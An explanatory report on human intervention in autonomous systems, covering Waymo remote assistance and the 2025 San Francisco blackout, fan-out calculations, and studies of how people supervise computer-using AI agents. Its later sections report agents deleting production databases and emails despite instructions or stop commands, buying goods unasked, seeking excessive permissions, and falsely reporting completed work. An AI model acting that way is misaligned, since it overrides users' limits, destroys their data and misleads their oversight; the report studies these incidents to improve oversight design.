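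California rules that took effect on 1 July 2026 require companies to answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. These officials can also order a company to direct its cars out of an area, or keep them away, within two minutes. Police can issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

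These limits should help when cars can move. They are less useful for a stuck car, because it can't obey an order to leave. Answering a phone call also doesn't free the car unless the person who answers can do something about it.

### Cars that didn't ask, and an officer's signal

In November 2026, California banned Waymo from the state's freeways. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes three cars that entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions. Another car tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo suspended freeway driving across the United States and filed two recalls, which require software changes.

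The recall over closed lanes shows a limit of remote assistance. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one isn't stuck, so it may not ask for help. Waymo's assistants can't be expected to step in, because they don't monitor cars for such mistakes. Either the car has to detect that something is wrong or somebody else has to be watching, and better answers from the assistants wouldn't change that.

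The other recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash that led to it, on 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

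An officer's hand signal is also a partial intervention, and in this crash its effect didn't last long enough. The telepresence robot in HI-DWA had a milder version of the same fault when it returned to its old path soon after the person let go of the joystick. The car could remember the order to stop until someone cancels it, but it could then wait forever if the officer walks away without doing so. It needs a rule for when the order expires, or it could ask a remote assistant whether anyone is still directing traffic.

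The car also has to decide whose signals to obey. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan asks what should happen if someone who isn't a police officer waves a car through a red light. A remote assistant can look for a uniform, but may have only a camera image. Waymo could instead phone the police to ask whether they have an officer at that intersection, which would be more reliable but could take minutes while the car blocks the road.

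## How many systems can one person look after?

In February 2026, Waymo had about one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars in its fleet. Whether that is enough depends on how long a car can drive without help and how long the help takes. Engineers use these two times to estimate fan-out, the number of systems one person can look after at once without performance getting worse.

### Neglect time and interaction time

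Neglect time is how long a system performs acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long one rescue takes. Suppose each robot runs for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. After freeing one robot, the supervisor has 9 minutes until it needs help again, which is long enough to free nine others. That makes ten robots in all. In general,

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

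If a slower interface doubles the interaction time to 2 minutes, fan-out drops to 5.5, so the supervisor can manage only five robots. At 3 minutes, fan-out drops to 4. Halving the interaction time to 30 seconds would raise fan-out to 19, and so would doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes. An interface that is twice as fast therefore helps as much as a robot that gets stuck half as often.

The result also depends on the minimum performance considered acceptable. *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems* (Crandall, 2003) describes a robot's performance as rising while a person helps it and falling after the person turns away. The person has to return before performance drops below the minimum. A lower minimum gives a longer neglect time and a higher fan-out, but the robots do worse on average. A fan-out figure therefore means little unless the designer also states the minimum performance.

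Under direct control, neglect time is close to zero, so fan-out is about one. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Crandall and Goodrich compare neglect to a slow connection. A supervisor who leaves one robot to help another in effect adds a delay to the connection with the first. Waypoints help with neglect for the same reason they help with a lagging network.

### What Crandall and Goodrich measured

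In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, Crandall and Goodrich had 40 people guide simulated robots through mazes in 120 ten-minute sessions. In each session, people either drove the robots with a joystick, gave them instructions such as "turn right at the next intersection", or placed a series of markers on a map for them to follow. Each person looked after two robots and did sums when neither was due for attention. The computer varied how long the robots had to manage alone.

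The researchers measured how fast a robot approached its goal, as a share of its top speed along the best route. They then calculated how often and for how long people had to step in to keep performance above half of its expected peak.

With the joystick, people got a robot up to speed within a few seconds, about ten seconds sooner than with the other methods. But the robot's performance fell to zero as soon as they turned away. Robots that followed map markers kept going longest, so people had to return to them least often. In most mazes, people also spent less time on each visit when using map markers than when giving turn instructions.

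In a simple maze, robots did better with turn instructions than with markers, but the operator had to do more work. Performance with turn instructions fell fastest as the mazes became more complex, so a fan-out measured in one building may be wrong for another. The joystick results are the weakest evidence, because they come from only 15 sessions and the software ended each turn at the joystick after ten seconds.

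The same research also reported a 35 percent gain in efficiency from shared control over direct control. That figure comes from a separate test with four people, which Crandall describes in his thesis. They drove a real robot around one floor of a university building with a joystick, once with help from the robot's software and once without, while solving sums with the other hand. The 40-person study didn't include this comparison, because the software helped with the steering under all three methods.

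Crandall scored performance by dividing the fastest possible time, 170 seconds, by the time each person took. The average score was 85 percent with shared control and 63 percent with direct control, a relative gain of 35 percent. People also spent 57 percent of their time on the sums with shared control, compared with 38 percent with direct control. All four did better with shared control and preferred it, unlike the participants in the telepresence studies, who were evenly split. The size of the gain is uncertain with so few people, and individual gains ranged from 26 to 43 percent.

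People kept one hand on the joystick while they did the sums, so the robot was never really neglected. If the time spent on sums counted as neglect time anyway, fan-out would be 2.3 with shared control and 1.6 with direct control. The test shows that shared control left people more attention to spare, but it doesn't show that they could have looked after a second robot.

### Why fan-out overstates capacity

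The supervisor with ten robots can keep up only if they get stuck one after another, each just as the last rescue ends. In practice, requests for help come in bunches. Suppose running times and rescue times vary randomly around their averages of 9 minutes and 1 minute, following the exponential distribution that simple queue models use. Each robot would then wait an average of 2 minutes for a rescue to start, and would work 75 percent of the time instead of 90. The supervisor would still be idle 17 percent of the time, because sometimes no robot needs help.

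The supervisor must also rebuild awareness at every switch. Cummings and Mitchell, who studied people supervising several drones, therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

Waiting time includes both the wait for a free supervisor and the time the supervisor needs to catch up. Suppose catching up takes 30 seconds. With five robots, the average wait for the supervisor would be about 74 seconds, and the formula gives a fan-out of 4.3, so five are too many. With four robots, the wait would be about 49 seconds and the fan-out 4.9, so the supervisor can look after four, not ten.

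Of the two kinds of waiting, only catching up uses the supervisor's time, because the supervisor is busy elsewhere while a robot waits in the queue. Adding the queue wait to the formula limits how long robots stand idle, so a designer who doesn't mind idle robots could give the supervisor more robots.

### A pool of supervisors

Waymo's request rates aren't public, but invented numbers can show how a shared pool of assistants behaves.

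If 70 assistants can each answer one request a minute, together they can handle 4,200 an hour. If 3,000 cars each need help once every two hours on average, they make 1,500 requests an hour, which keeps the assistants busy about 36 percent of the time. Bunching of requests hardly matters in a pool this large, as long as the cars get stuck independently. There would be 25 requests a minute on average, and usually between 15 and 35, far below the limit of 70.

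Now suppose something makes 1,000 of the cars request help 6 times an hour. Those cars send 6,000 requests an hour and the other 2,000 send 1,000, for a total of 7,000. The backlog grows by 2,800 an hour. After half an hour, 1,400 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one waits 20 minutes.

This simple calculation overestimates the queue's size, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send further requests. If an affected car sends a request only after ten minutes of driving, the queue stops growing once an answer takes a little over 8 minutes. But almost 600 cars would then be stopped at any moment.

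The staffing ratio is the same before and after the change. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* argues that the ratio shows Waymo's cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. It contrasts the ratio with China's, where regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles before loosening the rule. The argument is reasonable for an ordinary day, but in the example the same 70 people go from idle most of the time to overwhelmed. The ratio also counts Waymo's whole fleet, which isn't all on the road at once.

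### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and goes in turn. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The checks had worked during smaller power cuts.

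In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that some traffic signals were out from about noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Around 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Assistants fell behind, and some cars waited at dark intersections, adding to the traffic jams. According to Fortune (2025), some stopped in the middle of an intersection, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

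Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Mayor Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. About ten minutes later, Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park its cars or return them to their depots. It had begun returning cars at about 3 p.m. because some of its own facilities had lost power. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

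The city examined the episode at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. California's 30-second rule now sets a much stricter standard.

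Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, Waymo told the state regulator that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

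Some accounts, including the transportation authority's, describe the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. That is almost twice the number of Waymo cars in the area, which means many must have stopped more than once. Waymo points out that not all the stops happened at dark signals. Some cars may have stopped because of erratic drivers or ordinary traffic. But the count doesn't show how long cars blocked the road, and Waymo declined to tell the hearing.

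### Planning for averages

Waymo had reason to think it had enough staff because, according to its letter to Senator Markey, it plans staffing using request rates by city and time of day and forecasts of trips and mileage. This works well when problems are unrelated, such as a blocked lane in Phoenix and another in San Francisco, but less well when a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

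The day's total would not have looked alarming either. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every crossing had required an answer and all had happened in the six hours before Waymo suspended the service, assistants would have received fewer than 1,200 requests an hour. Seventy assistants, each answering one request a minute, could have handled more than three times as many. So the requests must have been much more concentrated, the answers much slower, or the assistants available for that type of question too few. Waymo describes a concentrated spike but hasn't published enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

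A stuck car can also cause other cars to get stuck. When it waits at an intersection, it holds up traffic, and other driverless cars may stop or ask for help. Stanford CIS noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so clearing the jam could require moving certain cars first. An assistant who sees only the car that sent the request may suggest a path that another Waymo car is blocking.

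At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on assistants in the Philippines in an emergency. A Waymo manager replied that the assistants' location "had no implications" for the disruption (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). That is plausible for the delay, because being overseas adds a fraction of a second and the queue held up cars for minutes. The number of assistants available matters more, and Waymo didn't say how many extra staff it had hired for emergencies.

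### Fewer questions, shared answers, more staff or safer stops

Waymo could reduce requests by having its cars make more decisions themselves. In the invented example, the backlog stops growing if the affected cars send 3.2 requests an hour instead of 6. Motional, another driverless car company, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026, after it improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. If the number of other requests stayed the same, total requests would have dropped by almost nine-tenths.

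The risk is that cars will stop requesting help when they need it. Waymo's cars crossed 7,000 dark signals, but the company hasn't published how many of those crossings an assistant confirmed, so the figure doesn't prove that the cars could have crossed unaided.

A better response to a power cut is to answer many cars' requests at once. Since December, Waymo has added a system for marking an area as blacked out, so that cars there have more context at a dark signal and send fewer requests. If this prevented 90 percent of the affected cars' requests in the example, demand would drop from 7,000 an hour to 1,600, which the existing staff could easily handle. Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner.

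A shared answer also spreads mistakes. Marking the wrong area may endanger hundreds of cars, while an assistant's wrong answer to one car endangers only that car. The shared answer should cover the power cut, not whether it is safe to go, because each car still has to check its own intersection, where the lights may have come back on or a police officer may be directing traffic.

Reserve staff can handle more kinds of trouble, but they are expensive and slow to arrive. The example would need at least 117 assistants, 47 more than are on duty, and most of them would have little to do on a normal day. If calling in the reserves took half an hour, hundreds of cars would already be waiting when they arrived. They would also need regular practice, as Bainbridge warned about operators who rarely take over. The city also had too few people answering the telephone, so extra assistants who only respond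 to cars would not have helped the dispatcher on hold.

Safe stopping places don't shorten the queue, but they make waiting less harmful. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This protects against causes of delay that nobody foresaw, because the truck responds the same way whatever the cause. Markey's office objects that the companies assume a vehicle can get off the road without guidance.

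City streets make this harder. At about 6 metres per car, the almost 600 waiting cars in the example would need 3.6 kilometres of free kerb. Many would have to stop before reaching the dark intersection, while they could still turn off. Even a parking area can be a bad place to wait if too many cars go there. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. The crowds and traffic that evening were also a shared cause, and marking blackouts on a map would not have helped with them.

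## How do people intervene in AI agents that work on a computer?

An AI agent can browse websites, fill in forms, edit files and run commands on a person's computer. The person can approve or refuse individual actions, edit the plan, check the work at chosen points, pause the agent, or take over the mouse and keyboard. An agent that continues after a mistake is more dangerous than one that stops, because it can delete a folder or send an email in seconds while nobody is looking. A stopped agent, unlike a stopped car, rarely blocks anyone's way.

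### How an agent works and gets stuck

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) describe the usual cycle in *When Should Users Check?*. The software captures the screen, and a vision-language model works out the next action from the image and the user's instructions. The agent then clicks or types, and the cycle repeats until the model judges the task complete. A coding agent follows a similar cycle, but it reads files and the output of its commands instead of screenshots.

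An AI agent working on a computer can get stuck in a loop, lack a password or permission, or have instructions that are too vague. For example, an agent told to "book a cheap hotel near the centre" doesn't know how cheap or how near the hotel should be.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how common these causes are in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When the agent stopped by itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13 percent, and to request missing passwords or access in 12 percent. When people interrupted it, they did so to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent of cases, and because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17 percent. The shares are rough because the company's own AI model, Claude, classified the cases.

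An early error that the agent carries forward is harder to catch because the agent keeps working. In a preliminary study, Zhou and colleagues had eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip. In one case, the agent's activity list recorded a click on 4 July as the start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July. An agent that continues may book flights and restaurants for the wrong date, and each later step will look correct by itself.

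### From approving a click to taking over the browser

Magentic-UI, a research interface from Microsoft, offers most of the available controls. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes how someone could use it to buy museum tickets. Before the agent starts, the user can edit its plan to use the museum's official website instead of a reseller's. If the agent struggles with the site, the user can take over the browser. The agent needs the user's approval before it pays.

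Editing the plan takes little effort because the agent hasn't done anything yet. However, a plan can't cover questions that nobody has thought of. In one task in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent had to compare annual passes with daily tickets for the Seattle Aquarium. Ticket prices varied from day to day, and three users who noticed this each wanted a different calculation. People also changed their goals once they saw what the agent had found.

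Approving actions one at a time lets the user refuse an action just before it takes effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, by default, Claude Code used to request approval before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant that people couldn't start a large task and walk away. A yes-or-no question also doesn't let the user correct the action. Four of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI wanted to suggest an alternative when it requested approval.

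A user can also pause an agent and redirect it, but has to know when to do so. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, one of the products in the preliminary study, let people take control of its screen during a task. Six of the eight participants said they were still unsure when to check. The agents that Zhou and colleagues reviewed sometimes paused by themselves, but only because they couldn't continue, for example without payment details, and not so that the user could check their work.

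The user can take direct control of the browser, which suits obstacles such as a login page or an awkward menu. After getting past the obstacle, the user can hand the browser back, provided the agent can continue the task from there.

### What the agent needs in order to resume

A fresh screenshot is not enough to continue a task properly. It shows the current page, but not how the work got there or what the user wants next. To resume after an intervention, the agent needs

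- the goal and any limits the user has set;
- the plan, including the last step the user confirmed;
- the state of its tools, such as open pages, logins, half-completed forms and versions of files;
- a record of effects outside the computer, such as payments and messages;
- the changes the user made while in control, and the reasons for them.

A user might take over from an agent that is shopping online, remove an expensive cheese from the cart and hand back control. If the agent works only from its original shopping list, it may add the cheese again. It can't tell from the cart alone whether the user rejected the cheese or removed it by accident.

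Zhou and colleagues describe how an agent can resume from a confirmed step. The user finds the first wrong step and explains the correction. The software treats all earlier steps as correct, and the agent replans the rest. Four Magentic-UI users wanted a similar way to return to one step, change it and continue from there.

Going back to an earlier step in its plan doesn't undo what the agent has already done elsewhere. If it has only selected 9 July on a calendar, it can select 4 July instead, but if it has paid for the hotel, it first has to cancel the booking, and the hotel may not refund the money. So the agent has to keep a record of these actions even when it discards the rest of its work. Otherwise, it may pay for a second room without cancelling the first.

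### Where to put the checks

Zhou and colleagues found that people handled errors in much the same way across different tasks and products. They looked at the final result, and if it was wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. They then explained how to fix it and waited while the agent redid the work. Seven of the eight participants were dissatisfied with checking only at the end.

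The researchers turned this pattern into a model that decides when the agent should pause for a check. Every check costs the user time, but an error that the user finds late costs more rework, because the agent has to redo everything that followed it. The model assigns each step a probability of success. If the first error since the last check is at step *m*, the model adds up

- the time to make the check;
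- the time to inspect each step from the last confirmed one up to *m*;
- the time to redo step *m* and every step after it up to the check;
- the expected time for everything that still needs confirming.

The software weights these totals by how likely each step is to be the first wrong one. It works backwards from the end of the task, choosing at each point the next check that gives the lowest expected time.

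Suppose a task has ten steps, a check takes 20 seconds, inspecting a step takes 2 seconds, and redoing a step takes 20 seconds. The table shows the average time that checks, inspections and rework add to the task under the model's assumptions.

| When the user checks | Each step succeeds 90% of the time | Each step succeeds 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At the end only | 174 s | 34 s |
| After steps 5 and 10 | 135 s | 49 s |
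| After every step | 247 s | 204 s |

With the less reliable agent, one extra check halfway saves about 40 seconds, while checking every step is worse than checking only at the end. With the more reliable agent, the halfway check wastes time. The best schedule depends on the agent's error rate, so designers have to update it as agents improve.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. On average, tasks took 13.54 percent less time with the model's intermediate checks than when people checked only at the end (228.86 seconds compared with 264.70). Intermediate checks saved about 29 percent of the time when the error came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5 percent slower when it came late.

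The average saving would be smaller in everyday use, because all the tasks in this comparison contained an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, the agent would complete about a third of such tasks without an error, and an extra check would only add time. If the check added 10 seconds to each of those error-free tasks, the average saving would drop from 36 seconds to about 21. The researchers based the success rates on test runs with the agents they studied, so the saving could be even smaller with a better agent.

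Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred checking at the end, and two had no preference. This preference was much clearer than the even split among users of telepresence robots, but those users were choosing between steering and letting the robot steer. The researchers compared the model's schedule with other intermediate schedules only in simulations. The experiment is good evidence for having some intermediate checks, but it doesn't show that people would do worse with checks at regular intervals.

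### Why people miss errors in the record

Another assumption of the model is that people always recognise an error when they check. Studies of action traces give reason to doubt this. An action trace is the record an agent displays of its plan, its actions, its reasons for them and what was on the screen.

In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI for several tasks at once. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list recipes, and ten of 12 attempts at the aquarium calculation. Six times, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it instead, and only three people noticed. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several checked it only if the final answer looked odd.

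The researchers then tried three shorter displays with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions, and another was a short text with links to evidence. The third was a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. People recognised wrong answers 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the text and 65 percent with the checklist. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website but not that it read the wrong price there.

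For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each item to highlighted evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Average | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
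| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display only because people accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the old one. The new display helped people find errors faster, but it didn't help them find more. It also made them more confident about the errors they missed.

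With so few participants, even these differences are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the time saving includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. The accuracy result is also consistent with a moderate improvement. Participants could use a browser and often redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit that would appear when people check quickly.

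The green ticks on the checklist may explain the false confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand but followed the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display marked it as met. One agent reported that it had added three items to an order, and the user believed it, although the cart contained only two. The ticks would be more useful if they depended on evidence outside the agent's account, such as the number of items in the cart.

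Missed errors also weaken the case for intermediate checks. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, a block of five steps has a 41 percent chance of containing an error. If people check each block, miss 11 out of 24 errors and never reject correct work, almost a quarter of the blocks they confirm will be wrong. The model treats a confirmed block as correct, so nobody will look there when the final result is wrong.

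### Doing the task for the user or with the user

An agent can leave some of the work to people instead of having them check finished work. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants built into the spreadsheet program Google Sheets and the design program Figma. One tried to carry out the whole task from a typed request. The other gave step-by-step instructions with pictures of the buttons to press, and offered to automate the simple steps. People could correct the details of a step before the assistant carried it out.

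| Average for 20 participants | Full automation | Guided help |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the spreadsheet task completed | 35.0% | 88.5% |
| Share of the design task completed | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| Trial-and-error attempts, all participants | 192 | 89 |

In most attempts with full automation, people undid something the AI had done wrong. For instance, it might colour an entire spreadsheet when the person wanted to colour only the values above 40 in one column. Several people described full automation as a gamble. With guided help, people spent the largest share of their attempts on adjustments such as resizing a shape.

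This experiment compared guided help with an automatic assistant, and nobody finished a task with the automatic one. The researchers had built it on GPT-4-generation models and let it fail on some complicated requests, to resemble products of the time. The results suggest that people get further with a partly capable assistant if they can correct each step, but they don't show that guided help would beat a newer agent that usually succeeds. Guided help would also take longer if the user only wants the finished product. Six of the 20 participants still favoured full automation, mainly computer science professionals who valued the time it saved.

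### When approval becomes routine

An approval prompt protects users only if they read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. The high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless, because attentive users would also approve 97 percent of prompts if only 3 percent were objectionable. It's also unclear how much more carefully users read plans, since they may disagree with plans more often than with commands.

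An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The check is part of auto mode, which the company has since made the default for many users. Safe actions go ahead without a prompt. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This rule resembles a detector for a stuck robot, because repeated blocks suggest that the agent needs help to make progress.

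The developer Simon Willison agrees that people can't safely approve an action every few steps, but points out that the check still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Also asking people to approve commands would hardly have helped, because the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. The testers may have caught mainly the most obvious dangers, which the software also caught.

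Anthropic wrote this account to justify a change to its own product. The testers in the experiment worked in a test environment with no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

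The company also examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but people chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Experienced users had already moved away from approving every action. According to Anthropic's earlier data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

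Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching for trouble. The Decoder is more sceptical and notes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Turns without approval prompts may also contain more actions, which gives people more opportunities to interrupt each turn. Measuring interruptions per action would show more clearly whether experienced users supervise more closely.

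People can also reserve their attention for risky work. A user can read every approval prompt when there are five a day, but probably not when there are 200. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four coding sessions at once and checks on them when necessary. When the agent reviews code that affects other teams, he goes back to approving its work himself. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

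### Controls between delegation and switching off

Many published accidents with AI systems happened because people couldn't limit or correct a system without turning it off. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. In 81 incidents, people couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the system. In 42, an attempt to stop it or hand over to a person failed. In another, overlapping group of 42, nobody could properly undo or repair the damage.

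In one of the failed stops, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting emails from a Meta employee's inbox. She repeatedly sent it stop commands from her phone, but it continued. She had to get to her computer to end the program, and by then it had deleted more than 200 emails. Her stop commands went through the same channel as her other instructions. A working stop button has to act on the program that runs the agent, so that it doesn't depend on how the model interprets a message.

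Limits that people set in advance can fail for the same reason. A founder told Replit's coding agent not to make any changes, but it deleted his company's production database. Wang and colleagues argue that a ban typed into the instructions is only a request that the agent weighs against others. If the founder had removed the agent's permission to change the database, the ban wouldn't have depended on the agent obeying it.

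Sometimes an agent acts too fast for even a perfect stop button to help. A coding agent from Cursor deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In 60 incidents, people could see the problem but had no real chance to act before it took effect, and 54 of these involved systems working with high autonomy. For actions this fast, the useful controls are requiring approval before a deletion and keeping a backup that the agent can't reach.

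Whether anyone can undo an action also depends on decisions made beforehand. Antigravity, a Google coding agent, deleted an entire section of a user's drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files mostly failed. Another agent, while testing what it could do in a gym's booking system, removed a member from a waiting list and couldn't restore the member's place. An "undo" button would not have helped in either case, because the files and the place were already gone.

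Wang and colleagues conclude that users needed controls between full delegation and switching the system off, and that few interfaces offered them. The incidents are convincing evidence of the need but weaker evidence of how rare such controls are, because a working pause button rarely leads to a published incident. The databases also favour severe and newsworthy cases. Of the 695 incidents, 453 involved systems with low autonomy, many of them chatbots, so the totals don't describe computer-using agents alone. Magentic-UI shows that designers can build most of these controls, although its users still missed errors.

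### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

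An action trace and a live view of the browser help meet the monitoring requirement, and users can override the agent by refusing an action. But the list doesn't include plan editing, intermediate checks or a way to resume after an interruption. Some systems may need these to meet the general requirement of effective oversight, but a designer who provides only what is on the list could leave users with few options between refusing an action and stopping the agent.

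It is also harder to "reverse" what an agent does, or to stop it in a "safe state", than it is with a system that only gives advice. A recruiter can ignore a recommendation to reject an applicant, but if an agent has already sent the rejection, the recruiter can only send a correction. If a user stops an agent halfway through moving 1,000 files, some will be in the old folder and some in the new one. To reach a safe state, the software would have to finish the move or reverse it, or at least record which files it had moved.

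These duties cover only high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire, so an agent that orders groceries would normally fall outside them. They also don't apply yet, because the EU has postponed some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### When the agent isn't stuck

An agent that exceeds its instructions may look productive. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his stored card. A monitor that checks for repeated actions, an unchanged screen or a lack of progress would not have flagged this, because the pages changed and the agent moved steadily through the shop until the order went through.

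This is the most common kind of failure in the 695 published incidents. In 261 of them, the system reached further or did more than the user had asked. Such failures can cause serious damage. Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

A monitor has to compare each action with the request to catch such failures. In an example Anthropic gives from its own use of auto mode, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and the check blocked it. This works best when the request sets a clear limit, as "read-only" does. "Find cheap eggs" is less clear, because some people who type it want the agent to buy the eggs.

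Restricting what the agent can do is more reliable than judging what the user meant. If the journalist's agent had been able to search shops but not to pay, it would have returned a list of prices.

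## Can a system learn from being rescued?

When a supervisor frees a stuck robot, the software can record what the person did and use it for training. These recordings are useful because they come from situations the robot can't yet handle. Ordinary demonstrations rarely include these situations, since a skilled person doesn't get into them.

### What good demonstrations leave out

The simplest way to teach a system by example is to record an expert doing the task and train a policy to copy them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tried this with the video game Super Mario Bros. Their expert was a planning program that played almost perfectly. The policy that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, and training on more of the expert's demonstrations didn't help. The expert always jumped well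 before reaching an obstacle, so it never showed how to get past one from right next to it.

Even rare mistakes can lead to many more if a policy doesn't recover from them. Suppose a policy makes one mistake per 1,000 steps in familiar situations, and a task takes 100 steps. If it recovers from each mistake immediately, it averages 0.1 mistakes per task. But if the first mistake leads somewhere unfamiliar and every later step is wrong too, the average is about 5. For a task of *T* steps and an error rate of ε, the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *T*²ε instead of *T*ε.

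### The training loop

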